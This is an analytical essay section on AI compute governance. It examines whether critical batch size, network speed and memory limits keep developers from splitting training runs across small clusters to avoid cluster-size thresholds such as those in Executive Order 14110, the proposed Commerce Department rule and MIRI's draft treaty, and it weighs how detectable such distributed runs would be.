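Clusters can also split a mixture-of-experts model by each holding some of its experts, which reduces the memory each cluster needs. In the usual design, tokens must travel to their experts and back at every expert layer, so delays build up as they do when clusters share individual layers. All the experts still belong to one run and share its batch.

A developer can avoid this traffic by training the experts as independent models, for example one for each subject. Each then has its own batch and critical batch size. Suppose the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model divided that model's 1.4 trillion training tokens among ten specialists of the same size. By the data law, each could use about 47 clusters before wasting 20% of its data, and all ten would finish in about 2.7 days if synchronization took no time. The single model took 9.3 days on 139 clusters.

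The developer would have used all 470 clusters productively, but would have ten models, each trained on a tenth of the text. That is useful to someone who wants ten specialists. It shortens the training of a single general model only if the developer can combine the specialists without losing much of what they learned.

Jaghouar and colleagues suggest merging models that have learned to reason in different subjects, and think this could let decentralized reinforcement learning use ten times as much computing. They say whether merging works for reasoning is an open question. The developer could merge the models once at the end or repeatedly during training, but repeated merging with a method such as DiLoCo would bring back the penalty for adding replicas.

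## What the limit means for rules based on cluster size

Training a frontier model takes a lot of hardware, so several rules and proposals require the owners of large clusters to register them. The critical batch size affects whether such a rule can stop a developer from splitting a run among smaller clusters, but less than one might expect.

### The thresholds

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. According to the Federal Register (2023), a cluster counted if its machines were in a single data center, were connected by a network of over 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second, which takes about 100,000 H100 chips at 16-bit precision. The order left it to the department to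 update this definition regularly.

In September 2024, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would require quarterly reports, published in the Federal Register as *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The proposal kept the figure of 10²⁰ but raised the network speed to 300 gigabits per second. It also dropped the reference to a single data center, so several buildings could count as one cluster if the links between them were fast enough. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters.

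*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much lower threshold. It is a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would require every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents to be monitored in a registered facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The treaty would also ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and would ban using more than 10²³ operations to train an existing model further. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval.

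MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) adds a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s. A limit on computing power alone does not restrict the size of the model replica a cluster can hold. MIRI expects the memory limit to make secret training more expensive and force it onto more sites.

| Rule | Clusters covered | Network speed | Training runs covered | Status |
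|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁰ operations per second, in one data center | over 100 Gbit/s | over 10²⁶ operations | revoked |
| Commerce Department rule | over 10²⁰ operations per second | over 300 Gbit/s | over 10²⁶ operations | proposal |
| MIRI treaty, 2025 | over 16 H100-equivalents (1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second) | over 25 Gbit/s between machines | approval from 10²², ban above 10²⁴ | proposal |
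| MIRI treaty, 2026 | the same, or over 1,280 GB of memory | the same | the same | proposal |

Besides using network speed to define a cluster, the treaty counts chips as one cluster if they share a site or work together over any network. It therefore forbids splitting a run among small clusters, however slow the links between them. Enforcing this is difficult because inspectors who find one small cluster may not be able to tell that it belongs to a larger network.

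Neither American text is in force. The White House (2025) told Congress that a new order had revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. AGORA (2024), a database of AI law, lists the Commerce Department rule based on that order as not finalized. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reports that the department also withdrew a draft rule on AI chip exports in March 2026. Under that draft, according to the business news site PYMNTS, export approval would have depended partly on how much computing power the buyer requested.

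No rule in force today appears to use a cluster threshold, although a recent or little-known one may exist. The best-known thresholds in current law apply to models. A reader's comment on MIRI's explanation of its own limits gives them as 10²⁵ operations for the European Union's AI Act and 10²⁶ for California's SB 53. Both count the operations used to train a model, so splitting the work among clusters doesn't change whether the law applies and can only make a violation harder to discover.

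### From one small cluster to many

Scher and colleagues write that limiting unmonitored clusters would make an illegally large run "infeasibly slow". Their calculation is for a single cluster of 16 H100s, which at 8-bit precision and 50% utilization would take 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Many clusters sharing the run would be faster, so the argument holds only if something prevents them from sharing it, and the critical batch size is a natural candidate.

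The critical batch size does not by itself prevent developers from splitting runs near the treaty's cap across many small clusters. The 70-billion-parameter run in the earlier example takes 5.9 × 10²³ operations, a little over half the cap. If synchronization took no time, adding clusters of 16 H100s could cut that run from years to about nine days before the share of data wasted reached 20%. By the same scaling, a run at the cap would take about two weeks. The critical batch size would keep any number of these clusters from finishing within three months only once a run reached around 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, 120 times the cap.

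Slow connections make the argument much stronger. Epoch AI considered training a model like DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, on computers with a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second. Each exchange of gradients would take about eight days, and the run has about 235,000 updates, so training would take some 5,000 years. Larger batches would reduce the number of exchanges, but under the published data law, even an unlimited batch would leave over 100,000 updates, and the run would still take more than 2,000 years.

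Scher and colleagues set the treaty's network speed at 25 gigabits per second, which MIRI describes as slower than the connections between AI machines but faster than almost any internet connection outside a data center. At that speed, exchanging the gradients of the 70-billion-parameter model takes about 90 seconds, so the shortest possible run is about 34 days. That is still feasible, though much longer than the day and a half the run would take if synchronization were instantaneous.

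Local-update training weakens the argument further because the ordinary critical batch size doesn't apply to it. The benefit of adding clusters may well shrink quickly there too, but a regulator can't rely on a limit that researchers have measured only for a different way of training.

Batch size therefore prevents small clusters from training very large models if the clusters synchronize at every step over slow links. It doesn't prevent them from training models near the treaty's cap over fast links. No one has tested whether it prevents them from training large models with local updates.

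### What a lower threshold changes

Suppose a regulator halves the permitted size of an unregistered cluster. A developer who wants to avoid registration now needs more clusters, but the number depends on how tight the deadline is. Let x be the deadline divided by the shortest possible training time before the change. If synchronization takes no time and each cluster keeps the same share of the batch, each step takes twice as long on the smaller clusters. The formula for the number of clusters then gives

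clusters needed after ÷ clusters needed before = 2(x − 1) / (x − 2)

| Deadline ÷ shortest possible time | Increase in clusters | Increase in total chips |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.04 times | 1.02 times |
| 10 | 2.25 times | 1.13 times |
| 4 | 3 times | 1.5 times |
| 2.5 | 6 times | 3 times |
| 2 or less | cannot finish | cannot finish |

If the deadline is loose, the lower threshold only doubles the number of sites needed, but if the deadline is tight, it pushes the run to a point where each added cluster speeds up training less. Eventually no number of clusters is enough to meet the deadline.

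The developer could also halve each cluster's share of the batch. Each step would then take as long as before, so twice as many clusters would finish training in the same time as before, even with a tight deadline. A lower threshold therefore slows training only once the shares cannot shrink further without making the chips run inefficiently.

Lowering a limit on each cluster's computing power does least to slow training where the network is already the bottleneck. A limit on memory would matter more there. When each exchange takes 60 seconds and each cluster processes its share in about 4 seconds, the chips are idle most of the time, and halving the size of the clusters adds only 4 seconds to each step. To finish the 70-billion-parameter run within 90 days, the developer would need about 9% more clusters, but far fewer chips in total, provided that the model still fit in memory. If each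 cluster's share were four times as large, the developer would need about 36% more clusters.

The size of the run also matters. Memory and minimum training time are serious obstacles to training a 700-billion-parameter model on clusters of 16 H100s, but not at the scale of the revoked American rule. A single cluster just under that rule's threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second, at 40% utilization, would complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in 29 days without any splitting. If a regulator lowered the threshold tenfold, ten clusters could do the same work. Meta's system already uses 10 to 20 replicas, so the critical batch size has little bearing on a threshold at that level.

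How long a training run can take depends on what the rule is for. A company racing its competitors has to finish within months. MIRI's treaty is meant to last until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely, possibly for decades, and a developer who broke it might be willing to wait. The critical batch size would limit that developer less, because it could use fewer clusters for longer. However, MIRI calls a two-year run unprecedented and thinks the authorities might detect it.

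### How serious the threat is

Epoch AI considers training over the internet feasible at frontier scale but thinks decentralized projects are unlikely to assemble frontier amounts of computing power this decade. At the end of 2025, the largest decentralized pretraining runs used about a thousandth of the computation used to train the largest models. The computation used in decentralized runs had grown by a factor of 20 a year since 2020, compared with 5 for frontier runs. If both trends continued, decentralized training would catch up in about five and a half years.

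To judge how long that growth could last, Epoch AI compared today's decentralized networks with other large networks. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second at its peak, enough for a run of about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. Bitcoin's hardware and facilities are worth about $30 billion, which would pay for an AI site capable of a run of about 3 × 10²⁷ operations. Epoch AI estimates that today's decentralized networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold.

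The forecast concerns small companies and volunteers who pool their hardware. It has little bearing on a government or wealthy company that already owns the chips and wants to spread them out. Even the Folding@home figure is 20 times MIRI's cap, though AI training is a different kind of work from protein simulation and would probably get less out of the same machines.

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish distributed training, in which one organization coordinates several sites, from decentralized training, in which a community contributes hardware without central control. Their main concern about thresholds is "compute structuring", in which a developer divides a run among cloud providers so that each part stays below the reporting limit. They think low-communication methods make this significantly more feasible, but they are unsure how likely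 anyone is to try it. It would be difficult to detect unless the providers shared information. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares the practice to splitting bank deposits to avoid money-laundering checks.

Kryś and colleagues still expect the largest companies to stay ahead. Low-communication training changes where the chips can be, but the developer still needs at least as many of them. Export controls and other limits on the supply of chips therefore remain useful even if limits on cluster size become less so. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also reports a much more pessimistic view from a researcher named Mueller, who argues that governing AI computing would require total control of distributed computing and considers such control unrealistic at best. His argument goes too far for frontier training, which depends on specialized, expensive chips, but it is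 a fair warning about rules that try to cover very small amounts of hardware.

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing power, see little immediate danger. They told the news outlet Transformer, in *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, that only about a dozen companies own enough data centers for frontier training, even when several locations are counted together. Governments could track those companies' chip purchases, and cloud providers know which customers rent large amounts of computing. Building fast connections between sites would also involve conspicuous construction.

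This is a good argument for frontier runs because it depends on who owns the hardware, and moving the hardware to smaller sites doesn't change that. It is much weaker for MIRI's cap. MIRI estimates that a run of 10²⁴ operations costs around a million dollars, an amount that many more than a dozen organizations can afford. Local-update training also reduces the need for new fiber. Transformer's article itself mentions that the situation could change because reinforcement learning needs less communication, and it quotes Ege Erdil of Epoch AI as saying that researchers don't understand the new methods well.

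Much of this disagreement is about what size of run a rule should prevent. Heim and Pilz can be right about a threshold of 10²⁶ operations while Kryś and colleagues are right to worry about lower thresholds.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), a MIRI study, concludes that developers could train frontier models on hardware below every proposed monitoring threshold, though at a higher cost. It also concludes that combining chip tracking with inspections, whistleblower programs and intelligence work would make such training detectable again.

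A threshold on cluster size can be useful even if it only makes a secret training network use more sites, because an investigator may need to find only one. For the same reason, MIRI could be right both that clusters of 16 H100s probably can't be monitored reliably and that such a network is highly unlikely to stay hidden. As an illustration, if each site had an independent 1% chance of discovery, the chance of finding at least one would be 10% for 10 sites, 63% for 100 and nearly 100% for 1,000. Real sites share suppliers and staff, so the chances aren't independent, and finding one site doesn't always reveal the rest.

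### What a regulator can infer

For a particular model, training method and network, a regulator can use the critical batch size to estimate the shortest possible training time and the number of clusters beyond which adding more would hardly speed up training. The regulator can't rely on it to limit total computation, because a slow run can use as much computation as a fast one, and extra clusters can train other models.

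The limit also doesn't apply to generating answers for reinforcement learning, which used most of the computing in INTELLECT-2. A regulator who looked only at the cluster that updated the model would have missed most of that run's hardware. MIRI's treaty includes reinforcement learning in its definition of a training run, which is a sensible precaution.

When the critical batch size is uncertain, a cautious regulator should assume a high value, because underestimating it may lead them to conclude wrongly that a run is impossible. A developer who overestimates it wastes some chips. Several common estimates are likely to be too low for a regulator to rely on. Noise scales tend to underestimate the critical batch size for language models, and measurements with AdamW may underestimate it for Muon or SOAP. If a new optimizer tripled the critical batch size at every scale without needing more data,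 the largest run that clusters of 16 H100s could finish in three months would grow about fourfold.

Regulators would therefore need to repeat several measurements as the technology improves:

- How the number of steps to a fixed loss falls as the batch grows, for each important new optimizer, with tuning at every batch size. The tests should include long runs and mixture-of-experts models, where the current evidence is thinnest.
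- How much extra data local-update training needs with dozens or hundreds of clusters, when each has enough work to keep its chips busy.
- How long computing and synchronization take on current chips and networks, and how much memory a small cluster contains.
- How much computation it takes to reach a dangerous capability.

The falling amount of computation needed to train a model could matter more than the critical batch size. MIRI cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about three each year, and thinks the recent decline may be much faster. At a factor of three, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²³ in two years. By Scher and colleagues' arithmetic, a single cluster of 16 H100s could train it in 81 days, without splitting the run.

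The treaty restricts research on better algorithms to slow this decline. In an emergency, the head of its technical body can also lower the cluster threshold immediately for 30 days. Keeping the change after that requires approval from the coalition's Executive Council. Scher and colleagues mention eight H100-equivalents as a possible new limit. If algorithms kept improving at the same rate, halving the threshold would offset only about seven and a half months of progress.
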